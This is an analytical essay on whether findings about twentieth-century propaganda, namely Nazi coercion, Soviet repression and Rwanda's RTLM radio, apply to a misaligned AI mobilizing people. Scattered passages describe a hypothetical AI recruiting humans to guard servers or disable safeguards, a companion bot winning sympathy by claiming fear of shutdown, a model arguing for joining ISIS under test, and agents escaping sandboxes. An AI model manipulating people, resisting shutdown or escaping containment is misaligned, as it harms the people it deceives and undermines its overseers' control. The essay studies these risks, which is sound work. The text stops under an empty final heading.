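# Broadcast propaganda and AI-driven mobilization: which lessons of the twentieth century carry over

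## What would it mean for the lessons of broadcast propaganda to apply to AI?

Broadcast propaganda is one message that a state or party sends to a mass audience, by radio, press, film or poster, to shape belief and conduct. The dictatorships of the twentieth century took it furthest. *Propagandized Adversary Populations in a War of Ideas* (Bishop, 2021) describes how these regimes commonly controlled newspapers, books, radio and film, vetted texts before publication, shut out foreign media, and taught the party's view of the world in schools and youth groups. Democracies made propaganda too, though mostly in wartime. Bishop counts persuasion as propaganda only when it relies on falsehood. That definition is too narrow here, because a true report of an enemy's crimes can mobilize people as readily as an invented one.

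Governments and parties mainly wanted mobilization, which means getting people to act for a cause, and seldom wanted belief for its own sake. Belief and action can easily occur without each other. A factory worker may believe every word of a broadcast and stay at home, while a coworker who believes none of it joins the parade because the foreman is recording who attends.

This record matters to AI safety because a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject, might persuade people to act for it. A program cannot stand guard at a data center, for example, but it might talk people into doing so. The AI would then be their principal (the person, body or AI on whose behalf someone acts), and they might not know it.

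### Early statements of the worry

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked what would happen if machine learning improved persuasion faster than people learned to resist it. Kokotajlo warned at the start that the essay was speculation. Most of it concerns people using persuasion tools on each other and on themselves. Kokotajlo expected slow progress and a moderate loss in society's ability to reason together, and suggested as a precedent that radio had assisted the violent totalitarian ideologies of the twentieth century.

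In the discussion under the essay, Kokotajlo sketched a stronger case, in which an AI agent persuades people to do its bidding until its followers conquer everyone else. The soldiers, managers and engineers are all human, and to an outsider the war looks like one group of people beating another. A reader objected that nobody could build a movement around an arbitrary machine goal, such as the stock example of making as many paperclips as possible, because people would find other ideas more attractive. Kokotajlo agreed. But the objection is much weaker if the AI recruits people for a cause they already support instead of announcing its own goal.

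Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) emphasizes the influence that comes from spending time with someone. Barnes doubted that a short exchange with an untrusted stranger could change anything important a person does, since evolution should have made people hard to influence that way. Friends and partners probably have far more influence, but their time is limited, while a companion chatbot's is not. Barnes proposed a benchmark in which people are each given a personalized AI persona. After some months, about half would have an emotional bond with it, and it would sway their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would. In one of the essay's pessimistic scenarios, companies fend off regulation by winning sympathy for companion bots that are "afraid" of shutdown. Barnes guessed that persuasion, as a danger separate from alignment failure, was perhaps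 a tenth as large as the standard alignment failures, but that about a quarter of catastrophic failures might involve society-wide persuasion.

Both authors wrote before ChatGPT existed, with little data on how people respond to a fluent machine.

### Two opposite inferences

People who bring history into this debate draw opposing conclusions from it. The alarming conclusion is that an AI's words could mobilize mass killing, because words have done so before. The historical premise is familiar. Bokova and Bloomfield (2016), writing about the hate propaganda of their own day rather than AI, argued that the Nazis used radio and film to win "the battle of ideas" among the well-educated citizens of a young democracy, and they called the example all too relevant. Many accounts of the Rwandan genocide give a similar role to RTLM (Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines), the station that broadcast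 hatred of Tutsis in 1993 and 1994.

Bishop's account partly supports the reassuring argument that propaganda was weak without force, so an AI's propaganda would be weak because an AI has no force. Force here means the coercive apparatus a state uses to punish refusal, including police, courts, prisons, militias and administrative sanctions. When the Bolsheviks, Nazis and Chinese Communists took power, fear cowed the adults, and the regimes needed years of schooling to turn the young into committed supporters. But Bishop also credits indoctrination with making soldiers fight on through terrible losses and civilians kill themselves rather than surrender, and fear of the police does not explain the suicides well.

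Both inferences apply a past outcome to AI without establishing what caused it. A lesson carries over only if that cause, or something else that would have the same effect, is present in the new case. The substitute can look quite different from the original. For example, an AI with money might hire guards where a state would conscript them.

The test applies to failures as well as successes. If radio propaganda changed few minds because speakers could not hear or answer listeners' objections, its failure would be weak evidence that an AI system that answers each objection as it is raised would fail too.

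Nazi Germany's foreign broadcasts illustrate the test and show how hard it is to apply. According to a Macmillan media textbook, early researchers judged Hitler's international radio programs a failure, because so many other messages competed with them in democratic countries. If that is right, the lack of competition helped the same propaganda at home, and an AI operating in an open society would not have that help. But listeners in Chicago and Hamburg differed in more than their choice of stations. The Gestapo could not punish Americans for switching off, no local party officials called at their homes, and the broadcasts appealed to grievances that were not their own. This one comparison cannot separate the effect of competition from the effects of these other differences.

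### From the hypodermic needle to the two-step flow

Media researchers have argued for most of a century over how much broadcasts can do by themselves. In the hypodermic needle model, or magic bullet theory, the media inject a message into a passive audience, and everyone reacts in much the same way. Later writers attribute this model to the early years of the field. Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* finds that strong claims about the Rwandan station's effects closely resemble the model, which four decades of empirical research have largely discredited.

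Much of the case against it came from Paul Lazarsfeld, an Austrian-born sociologist, and the Bureau of Applied Social Research at Columbia University. *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (Pooley, 2023) traces how the findings built up. In the late 1930s Lazarsfeld found that educational radio mostly reached people who were already educated, while the less-schooled listeners it was meant for chose lighter programs. *The People's Choice* (1944), a study of Ohio voters in 1940, found that few changed their minds and that the media rarely converted anyone, mostly reinforcing what voters already believed.

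The Bureau's later work on prejudice was even more discouraging. Its researchers interviewed 350 people who had read a comic book against racism and found that their attitudes had not improved and that, in some cases, the comic had reinforced their bigotry. Many readers of the comic strip *Mr. Biggott* missed its point, and others, often the prejudiced ones, reversed its message to protect their own views.

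Scholars call this body of results limited effects: mass media on their own rarely convert people and mainly strengthen the views they already hold. Other people did influence the Ohio voters. In *His Master's Voice* (2022), Lazarsfeld's colleague Elihu Katz recalls the resulting suspicion that these everyday "opinion leaders" paid more attention to political messages in the media than the people they influenced did. This led to the two-step flow hypothesis, which holds that ideas often pass from radio and print to opinion leaders, and from them to less active people. Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the hypothesis further in *Personal Influence* (1955). Katz's 1957 review of the evidence, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, concluded that successive studies had largely corroborated and considerably refined it.

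Jeřábek (2011), in *Merton and Lazarsfeld*, quotes the media scholars Peter Simonson and Gabriel Weimann, who read "limited effects" to mean that propaganda can be quite powerful, but only under limited conditions. Lazarsfeld and the sociologist Robert Merton had named three such conditions in 1948: propagandists have the field to themselves (monopolization), they steer existing attitudes instead of trying to replace them (canalization), or personal contact backs up the broadcasts (supplementation). Lazarsfeld and Merton then applied the list to American campaigns against racial prejudice. The campaigners had no monopoly, wanted to change attitudes rather than reinforce them, and rarely paid for local staff, so their poor results were unsurprising. Checking for these conditions is close to the test for whether a lesson about broadcast propaganda carries over to AI.

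The same test applies to the limited-effects findings. The Bureau worked in a country with competing media and free elections, and Pooley shows that its patrons paid for answers about short-term persuasion. Its researchers could not measure how ten years of a single permitted point of view affects a population. Katz's *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld* describes much of the field's later history as continuing arguments with Lazarsfeld, though the evidence still ran against the idea that campaigns cause massive change.

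In the two-step flow, a chatbot resembles both radio, because it reaches a mass audience, and an opinion leader, because it talks with one person at a time. Whether it can influence people as an opinion leader does depends on why personal contact worked. A chatbot can supply the back-and-forth of conversation, but it may have no substitute for a listener's wish to keep a neighbor's good opinion.

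### Six candidate causes

Lazarsfeld and Merton drew up their conditions for effective propaganda with a democracy in mind. The list for the dictatorships must be longer and include reach, silenced rivals, coercion, organization, credibility and existing hatreds.

Reach is how many people a message gets to, and how often. A broadcast may also create common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. For joint action, this could matter more than the size of the audience. *To Constantly Swim against the Tide Is Suicide*, a chapter on the press during the Nazis' rise, points to anti-Nazi publications with millions of readers who voted for Hitler anyway. This is good evidence that a large readership does not by itself bring political influence, but it does not show that the Nazis' own agitation was ineffective.

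Weckel writes in *Audiences of Nazism* that after 1933 the new German government pressed publishers, directors and producers to get rid of people it considered undesirable, until rival interpretations of events no longer competed in public. German audiences still made choices, Weckel adds. The silencing of rivals is hard to separate from coercion, because the same threat that keeps editors quiet also makes people turn out for parades. Coercion can make people act without persuading them, so crowds in a dictatorship are poor evidence of belief.

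Organization means having people who work directly with the public. In Communist parties, trained and disciplined party workers called cadres carried out policy among ordinary people, and agitators each explained the party line in person to a small group at work or at home. They did the face-to-face work that Lazarsfeld found missing from American campaigns.

Credibility depends on who seems to be speaking. A propagandist who lacks it can try to gain some through black propaganda, which is falsely attributed to another source. An AI that poses as a human on a forum does much the same.

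The lesson about existing hatreds depends on whether propaganda worked by activation or by conversion. Activation gets people to act on a belief, hatred or loyalty they already hold, while conversion gives them a new one. If the twentieth-century successes were mostly activation, a misaligned AI could still exploit an existing quarrel, but it would struggle to win people to an aim of its own. This is the paperclip objection again, and here we can check it against the historical record.

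### What the evidence on AI consists of

The larger body of evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell a model to persuade people, compare that group with a control group, and report the difference in percentage points. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, stress that models now respond to users in real time, so persuasion is no longer limited to fixed messages. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of this research, notes that people or AI systems told to change someone's opinion will probably mix rational argument with manipulation, and that the two are often hard to separate.

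A model's willingness to persuade is separate from its skill at persuasion. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a study by researchers at the AI safety organization FAR.AI, tested whether models would try. When prompted to persuade a user to join ISIS, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced empathic and coercive arguments. In all such work, the model is acting on the experimenter's behalf. The results are therefore evidence of what a model can do, or will do on request, but not of what it would do with aims of its own.

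The remaining evidence concerns attachments to AI systems that nobody planned as recruitment. In 2021, Barnes noticed that some users of Replika, a companion app, seemed to think it was sentient. Some advised others to shut the app down when they were not using it, because their Replika had said that it suffered when left alone. Barnes could not tell how typical these users were. The company wanted customers to keep coming back and was not trying to start a movement. Even so, these users were acting, in a very small way, for what they took to be a machine's interests, and urging others to do the same.

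No documented case has turned up of a misaligned AI running a mobilization campaign. The nearest incidents of 2026 involve AI agents, systems that handle tasks on their own, and they differ from mobilization because an agent can break into a computer without recruiting anyone. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) covers hacking by agents without human supervision. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents escaped the software "sandboxes" that were supposed to contain them, and objects to the word "rogue" as unhelpful anthropomorphism. The lack of a documented campaign is only slightly reassuring, since agents this capable are new and a campaign under false names would be hard to trace. For now, the argument over AI recruitment has to rely on experiments, scattered cases of attachment like those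 of the Replika users, and the comparison with human propagandists.

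## How much of totalitarian propaganda's success was due to coercion?

Historians have debated this question at length in the case of Nazi Germany. In the decades just after 1945, most described a police state whose citizens had little freedom of thought or action. Evans (2007), in *Coercion and Consent in Nazi Germany*, traces how that view changed from the late 1960s. Local studies found a wide range of popular attitudes, and the Gestapo, the secret police, proved much smaller than people had supposed. By the 2000s several historians were calling the Third Reich a "dictatorship by consent", a view Evans rejects. If those historians are right, Hitler's government could have kept most of its support without its police, and an AI without police would be at little disadvantage.

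### The case for consent

Robert Gellately argues that the Nazis did not need widespread terror to establish themselves. He says they aimed terror at small groups of outsiders, such as vagrants, habitual criminals and Communists, and that most other Germans knew about the concentration camps and approved. Hans-Ulrich Wehler attributes a broad consensus to Hitler's charisma and to "bread and circuses". He says the older picture of a decent majority at the mercy of a gang of desperadoes gave postwar Germans an alibi. Götz Aly argues that prosperity and social equality won people over and that the machinery of terror was tiny. In 1937 the Gestapo had just over 7,000 employees in a country of more than 60 million, and in 1936 the camps held only 4,761 people.

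In the 1990s, the historian Eric Johnson and the sociologist Karl-Heinz Reuband surveyed elderly Germans who had lived under Nazi rule. Most said that they had at some point taken a positive or mainly positive view of Nazism, and few had ever been afraid that the Gestapo would arrest them. Johnson and Reuband concluded that Hitler and his movement were so popular that the regime rarely needed terror to enforce loyalty.

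This is the most direct evidence for consent, but anyone still alive to answer in the 1990s had been young under Hitler. Most respondents were born between 1910 and 1928, and Evans points out how much age mattered. In Berlin, 62 percent of those born from 1923 to 1928 had been positive or mainly positive, against 35 percent of those born from 1911 to 1916. The figures were 65 and 39 percent in Dresden, and 45 and 21 percent in Cologne. Germans who were already middle-aged in 1933 may well have been less positive still. Johnson and Reuband also asked whether people had believed in National Socialism, admired Hitler and shared Nazi ideals. Only 18 percent said yes to all three questions, and 31 percent to two.

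The answers about fear are hard to interpret. Lisa Pine notes in her review of their book, *Up in smoke goes the lie that the Holocaust was a big secret* (Times Higher Education, 2006), that most Germans knew they would escape punishment if they broadly went along. The threat of punishment may therefore have kept people compliant even if they rarely worried about it. Most of the same respondents also remembered having to watch what they said to strangers and known Nazis.

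### Courts, block wardens and lost jobs

Evans objects mainly that the Gestapo and the camps were only a small part of the coercion. In 1933 the authorities detained perhaps 100,000 Germans without trial, most of them Communists and Social Democrats, and some 600 or more died in custody. By 1935 fewer than 4,000 of these prisoners were left, largely because the ordinary courts had taken over political repression. That is why Aly's count for 1936 is so low. A new law made planning to alter the constitution punishable by beheading, and this offense came to include handing out leaflets that called for a return to democracy. In 1935 the state prisons and penitentiaries held 23,000 inmates classed as political offenders, several times the number in the camps. In 1937 the courts handed down 5,255 convictions for high treason.

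The parties the Nazis suppressed had wide support. In the last free national election, in November 1932, the Social Democrats and Communists together won 13.1 million votes and the Nazis 11.7 million.

Many more people faced penalties short of prison. Civil servants, teachers and postal workers joined the party under threat of dismissal. Pupils who stayed out of the Hitler Youth risked leaving school without the certificate they needed for an apprenticeship. Block wardens, low-level party officials who each watched over a block of homes, could stop a family's welfare benefits or report someone to the district party office. With their assistants and deputies, they numbered two million by the start of the war.

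The regime's plebiscite majorities of up to 99 percent are weaker evidence of popular support once coercion is taken into account. Gellately called such results "remarkable" evidence of popular backing, but Evans describes stormtroopers marching voters to polling stations where the booths were missing or bore the label "only traitors enter here". In some districts the yes votes reportedly outnumbered the electors. Evans thinks Hitler would probably have won a free vote on union with Austria in 1938, though by nothing like 99 percent, and might have lost one in 1934 on becoming head of state. Gellately also cites people's readiness to denounce offenders, but Lippe, which had 176,000 inhabitants, recorded only between 3 and 51 denunciations a year.

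When the Nazi regime collapsed in 1945, trade unions, Social Democratic and Communist organizations, and strikes reappeared almost immediately. A great many workers had kept their old loyalties through twelve years of propaganda with no lawful competition. But we cannot infer from the revival how many other workers had come to view Hitler more favorably.

Longerich (2025), in *Unwillige Volksgenossen* (roughly, "reluctant national comrades"), reopened the argument with about 5,000 reports on the public mood, most of them written by police, judges and officials for their superiors. Longerich concludes that most Germans disagreed with the regime's central ideological principles but went along anyway, and that a totalitarian dictatorship can therefore pursue its aims without majority consent. However, the officials had reason to be careful, and the evidence for 1936 to 1939 relies heavily on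 Bavaria. There were no opinion polls to settle the matter, and Welch warns in *Manufacturing a Consensus* (1993) that the opinions people voiced under such a regime did not necessarily reflect what they felt.

Both sides accept that the great majority of Germans cooperated or at least put up with the regime, so much of the dispute is about what they believed. Evans seems right that coercion influenced their conduct at least as much as propaganda did. The best available clue to their beliefs is the age gap in Johnson and Reuband's survey. Younger Berliners liked the regime much more than older ones, and fear of the police does not easily explain the difference, because both groups lived under the same police. Schools and the Hitler Youth explain it better. But by 1939 the state had made the Hitler Youth compulsory and outlawed nearly all rival organizations, so force helped even where people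 were really persuaded.

### Four ways force helps a propagandist

A totalitarian regime can use force to silence rivals, punish people who refuse to comply, and make people feign support. The threat of force also means that propaganda can serve as a warning even to people who don't believe it. An AI might have only some of these advantages.

Silencing rivals matters because their messages also persuade. Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, showed people in China short videos about a proposed public security law and measured their willingness to send the government comments on it. Nationalist videos supporting the law cut willingness to send critical comments by 4.8 percentage points, while critical videos raised it by 6.6 points. If that pattern is typical, a government that lets its critics broadcast as freely as its supporters may gain nothing from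 its propaganda. However, the experiment covered only one law, and sending a comment is a small act.

Punishing refusal gets people to act whether or not they are persuaded, which makes it hard to tell obedience from conviction. In Nazi Germany, stormtroopers knocked on doors to demand contributions to the Winter Aid charity. When the regime held local votes on abolishing Catholic schools, it threatened to take child support away from parents who would not vote in favor. By 1939 it had forced more than a million workers into munitions and other war-related industries. The same problem arises with the Rwandan killers of 1994, some of whom acted under threat.

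The economist Timur Kuran called this kind of feigned support "preference falsification". People misrepresent in public what they want in private because of how they expect others to react. Each person who feigns support makes the supporters look more numerous, so the next doubter feels more alone and risks more by speaking up. The process can also reverse once a few people dare to protest and others discover how many agree with them. Kuran used preference falsification to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months.

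Rulers who coerce people into showing support cannot tell who is loyal and who is afraid. The Nazi leaders made this problem worse by shutting down reports on the public mood. Longerich records that Göring ended the Gestapo's reports in Prussia in 1936 because he found them too negative, and that the security service's main series ended in 1943 because of a similar complaint from Goebbels, the propaganda minister.

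### Propaganda that nobody believes

Propaganda can also intimidate people who do not believe a word of it. Lisa Wedeen's study of Syria under Hafez al-Assad described a cult of the president so extravagant that few Syrians can have believed it. They had to behave as if they did, and their doing so showed everyone how far the regime could make people comply. Haifeng Huang's *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) turned a similar idea into a general theory, which runs roughly as follows:

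1. Citizens cannot directly observe how strong their government is. They need to know, because protest against a strong government will probably fail and the protesters will suffer for it.
2. Filling classrooms, streets and the evening news with propaganda takes money and organization. A weak government would struggle to do it.
3. People who see propaganda everywhere therefore infer that the government is strong, even if they find the content ridiculous.
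4. They become less willing to protest, though they like the government no better than before. They also know that everyone else has seen the same display.

A blog post about the article, Abandoned Footnotes' *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), uses a comparison from the historian Paul Veyne. People standing below Trajan's Column in Rome cannot make out most of its carvings, but they can see that the emperor was able to put it there.

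Huang tested the theory on students at a Chinese university who had to take courses in political education. The courses bored nearly everyone, and only 8 percent of the students said they studied for them even somewhat actively. Students who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it strong at maintaining social control and less willing to take part in dissent. The blogger at Abandoned Footnotes wondered whether the better students were just better judges of the government's strength. A commenter signing as "HF" replied that the analysis controlled for academic standing and that attention to the lectures varied for other reasons too. That helps, but the students still decided for themselves how closely to listen, so those who listened closely may have differed from the rest in other ways.

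*The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (Huang 2018) reports an experiment with 598 people recruited through a Chinese crowdsourcing site. They were randomly assigned to see either no propaganda or one of three real pieces: a gushing poem about Xi Jinping, an editorial attacking an outspoken tycoon, or a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers had liked a widely ridiculed television gala. As a group, those who saw propaganda thought worse of the country's overall situation than the control group did and were more interested in moving abroad. They were also about 7 points less willing, on a 100-point scale, to join a protest. The gala report, the blandest of the three, reduced willingness to protest but did not clearly change opinions by itself.

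The study measured stated willingness rather than whether people turned up, and its sample was better educated than the country as a whole. The propaganda probably did more than make people guarded about a dangerous question, because they became more critical in their other answers, which frightened respondents would be unlikely to do.

### What fear bought in the Red Army

If coercion makes people comply but like the regime less, they should do little more than they must. *Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov, 2022) tests this among Soviet soldiers in the Second World War. In the 1930s, Stalin's police had arrested huge numbers of people, often to fill regional quotas and with little regard to guilt. A few years later, the state sent men from the same towns and villages to fight.

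Their model gives each soldier a private motivation to fight, m, and an amount of prewar repression near home, r. Repression alienates him, so left to himself he would choose an effort of m − αr, where α measures how strongly it alienates. But it also teaches him that the state punishes shirkers. If his effort a falls short of the effort A that his commanders order, he expects a penalty that grows with r and with a second constant, δ. He picks a to minimize

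(a − (m − αr))² + δr(A − a)²

and the penalty term drops out once he does at least what his orders require. Suppose A is 10, and r, α and δ are all 1. A reluctant soldier with m = 2 would make an effort of 2 without repression, and makes 5.5 with it, because his fear of punishment outweighs his alienation. An eager one with m = 12 drops from 12 to 11. He already does more than his orders require, so only the alienation affects him. Both end up closer to the ordered level.

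To test the model, Rozenas and colleagues linked military records for about 11.6 million soldiers to more than two million prewar arrests, and counted the arrests within 10 kilometers of each soldier's birthplace. They compared men born in the same 25-by-25-kilometer square. In a separate analysis, they compared men born near regional borders where the police had made more arrests on one side than on the other. The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of going from no arrests near the birthplace to 32, a fairly low level for the sample.

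| Outcome | Share of all soldiers | Effect within the same square | Effect at regional borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 | +6.3 |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | 25.6% | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Medal for valor | 17.9% | −0.7 | −3.1 |

Soldiers throughout the army heard much the same official propaganda, so differences in propaganda are unlikely to explain these results. Rozenas and colleagues also found little sign of discrimination, which could have produced the same results if commanders had sent men from suspect districts to the worst places and denied them medals. These men won promotion as often as others and were no more likely to serve in the infantry. The effect on deaths and injuries also persists among men serving in the same unit in the same month. However, the effect on medals almost disappears in that comparison, and the overall effect on flight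 is only marginally significant in the main results. The evidence that repression increased obedience is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced initiative.

The effects on soldiers' chances of dying or fleeing peaked in the late summer of 1942, just after Stalin ordered the army to set up units to detain or execute retreating soldiers. Memories of the 1930s may have mattered most when he renewed the threat.

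### What an AI without police would lose

An AI without police or courts cannot itself punish people for refusing, as a totalitarian state could. It cannot stop anyone's child support or send anyone to a munitions factory unless people with the power to do so act on its behalf. Otherwise, it has to persuade, pay or deceive people to get their cooperation.

It also no longer signals power. Huang's reasoning applies only if the display is expensive and the government behind it can punish people. AI can produce millions of pages of text for very little money, so the volume gives people no reason to fear refusing. Without the intimidation, crude propaganda has only the other effect found in Huang's experiment, which was to lower people's opinion of whoever put it out.

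Preference falsification, in which people hide their real views, can happen out of fear of losing friends or customers as well as fear of the police. A large enough movement can apply that social pressure by itself, but an AI that starts without followers cannot. The AI may get more honest answers, though, because people who are not afraid of a chatbot can tell it why they disagree. It can then respond to their actual objections, which Goebbels could rarely do.

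An AI also cannot close a newspaper. The Nazis kept competing views from German children for years, but an AI is free of competition only while a private conversation lasts. The user can then ask a friend, a search engine or another company's model.

These losses may matter less to a persuader than they seem to, because coerced support is shallow. *What Are We Fighting for?* (2014), a study of Soviet wartime loyalty, describes how Red Army men from the newly annexed western borderlands left their posts and went home when the Germans invaded in 1941. The German labor movement's return in 1945 also suggests that coerced support is shallow. Willing helpers keep helping when nobody is watching and use their own judgment, so they would be more useful than a frightened crowd to an AI that wanted a few engineers to disable a safeguard.

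But shallow support was enough for the dictators' purposes. Most of Stalin's soldiers did not desert, and Hitler's government fought a world war and murdered millions even though, if Longerich is right, most of the population did not share its principles. An AI that needed millions of people to make heavy sacrifices would be at a serious disadvantage without the power to compel them.

However, a police state needs people willing to do the coercing. Evans estimates that several million Germans, out of 80 million, were willing to play some part in the coercive apparatus. Fear kept some of them obedient, since party members were also tried for careless talk. But the first recruits had joined before the party could use state power to threaten them, and it already had 11.7 million voters in November 1932.

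## Did radio or local authorities mobilize the killers in Rwanda?

Radio's contribution to the Rwandan genocide of 1994 is hard to measure because the station that called for the killing had an army, militias and a dense network of local officials on its side. The genocide has nonetheless become, as Straus puts it, "a textbook case" of hate speech on the radio leading to mass killing.

Most Rwandans were Hutu, and about one in ten was Tutsi. In October 1990 a mainly Tutsi rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), invaded from Uganda. The Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana, signed a peace agreement with the rebels in August 1993, despite opposition from Hutu hardliners. On April 6, 1994, attackers shot down his plane. Within days extremists had taken over the government and begun to exterminate the Tutsi. At least 500,000 people died before the RPF won the war in July. *Who killed in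 Rwanda's genocide?* (McDoom 2013) estimates that the killers murdered about three-quarters of the Tutsi population, and that one Hutu man in five committed at least one act of violence.

Hutu hardliners launched RTLM in July 1993, and it quickly became the most popular station in the country. *Echoes of violence* (Li, 2004) quotes a woman who turned on the radio the morning after the president's death. The state station, Radio Rwanda, was playing classical music, while RTLM had the news. RTLM's announcers called Tutsi *inyenzi* (cockroaches), referred to killing as "work", and sometimes named people and places to attack.

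Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers, compared radio in Rwanda to the voice of God. The journalist Samantha Power wrote that killers often carried a machete in one hand and a radio in the other. Straus finds that people who claim the station drove the genocide argue either that its broadcasts taught Hutu to hate and fear Tutsi, or that they gave orders that listeners obeyed because the orders seemed to come from the authorities.

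### Four tests of the radio explanation

Straus first considered RTLM's range. If the station drove the killing, which was nationwide, it should have had listeners nationwide. But a radio technician told the international tribunal for Rwanda that RTLM had only two transmitters. One covered Kigali, the capital, and a few areas to the south and east. The other, on Mount Muhe, reached parts of the west. If the technician was right, people in much of the north and south could not hear the station.

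The next test was whether the timing of the killing matched RTLM's reach. Straus compared estimates of when the killing began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes (districts of many villages) with four guesses about where people could hear the station. If the whole country could hear it, the killing should have started everywhere at once, but in some regions it took two weeks or more to begin. If mountains blocked the signal, the killing should have started first in low, flat country, yet it started early in some of the highest areas. The range that the technician described fit the timing better, since the killing started early in most of the places within it, but the killing also started early in many places outside that range.

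Straus also looked at whether attacks followed particular broadcasts. Some did in and around Kigali, and the tribunal's judgment lists about ten cases in which RTLM named a person or place and an attack followed. Straus points out that even 200 such cases would be a small fraction of all attacks.

Straus also examined the content of the broadcasts. In 34 transcripts, covering about 2,070 minutes of airtime, he counted calls to be vigilant, to fight or kill, and to defend the nation, along with the words "exterminate" and *inyenzi*. Such language was more frequent and more virulent after May 7, when most of the victims were already dead. This is the weakest of the four tests, because only four of the transcripts definitely come from the genocide's first month. Straus acknowledges that more violent broadcasts from those weeks may not have been recorded or may have been lost.

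The last test was a survey of 210 convicted killers who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons in 2002. Of the 176 who answered when asked directly whether radio had led them to take part, about 85 percent said no. Nobody named radio as the most important reason for taking part, or for the genocide as a whole. They cited pressure from other Hutu, obedience, fear of the war, revenge, and the chance to loot or gain land.

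They gave similar accounts of how they joined. Local leaders and violent young men formed a core group, which then recruited other Hutu men for manhunts and roadblocks. The group went from house to house and also found recruits at markets, in bars and at meetings that local officials had called.

Convicted killers may lie, as Straus accepts. But a prisoner looking for an excuse could have blamed the radio as easily as his neighbors, so it is unclear why so many would hide its influence. A bigger problem is that the survey could miss indirect influence. A man who joined because a militia leader came to his door would truthfully say that radio had not influenced him, even if the leader had come because of something he heard on RTLM.

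The other 15 percent gave answers suggesting that this did happen. They tended to be younger than the rest, had committed more violence, and were more likely to have led it. Straus cannot tell whether the station made them more violent or whether the most violent men liked the station. Several of those who denied any influence said the broadcasts were meant for the authorities.

### What the hills reveal

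To measure RTLM's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened in the same places without it. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014) estimates this from Rwanda's terrain. A hill between a village and the transmitter can block the signal, and whether there is a hill in the way should be unrelated to how much the villagers hate their neighbors.

Yanagizawa-Drott used software of the kind radio engineers use to predict reception in 1,065 villages. The other data came from the *gacaca* courts, community courts that tried people for crimes committed in the genocide. The analysis compared villages in the same commune, and adjusted for distance from the transmitter and for each village's own altitude and ruggedness, since all of these might be related to violence in other ways. In simplified form, the equation is

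log(h) = βr + controls + commune effect

where h is the number of people prosecuted in a village and r is the share of its area with reception. The estimate of β was about 0.5. A village with full reception would therefore have about e^0.5, or 1.65, times as many participants as an otherwise similar village with none.

Few villages had full reception, so the effect on the whole country was much smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of about 51,000 people, 9.9 percent of the total, to RTLM. The share was 6.5 percent for what the study calls individual violence and 29 percent, or about 22,000 people, for militia violence. "Militia violence" is an approximate label for the courts' most serious category, which also included officials, planners and people accused of rape.

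Most of RTLM's effect on militia violence came from reception in nearby villages. More people joined in militia violence where more people in villages within 10 kilometers could hear the station, whether or not their own village had reception. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 16,000 of the 22,000 to these spillovers and 6,000 to reception in the village itself. The study found no such spillovers beyond 10 kilometers or for individual violence.

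This fits what killers told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld. One said the toughest pressure on his group came from enthusiastic militiamen who arrived from the neighboring hills. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the spillover estimate extends down to about a quarter of the central figure, so the true number of extra militia members could be far lower.

Two checks support the main finding. Reception of Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme than RTLM, had no detectable effect on violence, so a radio signal alone was not enough. In a household survey from 1999 and 2000, women in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children. The difference was mainly among sons, as expected given that the killers targeted males.

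The broadcasts also had less effect where more Hutu had been to primary school. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people who could read had other sources of news, since Rwanda had dozens of newspapers at the time. If so, competing news sources weakened the propaganda even during the genocide.

Yanagizawa-Drott leaves open whether the station worked by making people hate. It also told listeners that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsi or taking their property, and that Hutu who refused to join in would count as accomplices of the enemy. Listeners had good reason to believe the threat, because the army and militias killed thousands of moderate Hutu. Some of the 51,000 may therefore have joined because they correctly understood from the radio what the army and militias wanted.

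### Reception is not the same as listening

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objects that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive the signal rather than who listened. In the 1991 census, 34 percent of households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's data only about 20 percent of the population had reception. People may have listened in places the data do not capture. Researchers found that farmers in Zambia and Kenya took portable radios to the fields, and Rwandan farmers often worked on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. Others listened at a neighbor's house or in a bar.

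Danning is right that the measure is crude, but this does not explain why Yanagizawa-Drott found an effect. If people in a village with poor reception listened nearly as much as people in a village with good reception, the two villages would differ little in how much propaganda they heard, and comparing them would tend to understate its effect. An error that exaggerated the effect would have to vary systematically with the terrain. Danning suggests a possible source of such an error. A government program had encouraged families to move to hillsides or valley bottoms, and the shape of the land may have affected both where they settled and how well the software predicted their reception.

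Danning also tested whether the reception data help to predict violence. Danning fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages, used it to predict participation in the rest, and repeated this with 100 different random divisions. Given a random pair of villages, the model picked the one with more participants 64.4 percent of the time with the reception data and 64.5 percent without them. Danning concludes that reception is probably too imprecise a measure of listening. But a small, real effect can also add almost nothing to predictions when villages differ in so many other ways.

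Danning cites two studies by the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm. One found no significant relationship between RTLM coverage and the amount of killing in a commune. This does not settle whether the broadcasts increased the killing, because Yanagizawa-Drott's evidence comes from differences between villages in the same commune, which are lost in a commune average. The other study found that the killing started earlier in communes with better coverage, which is some evidence against Straus's conclusion about timing.

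RTLM probably increased participation, because the contrast with Radio Rwanda is hard to explain otherwise. The estimate that the effect was 10 percent is much less certain.

### How people used the broadcasts

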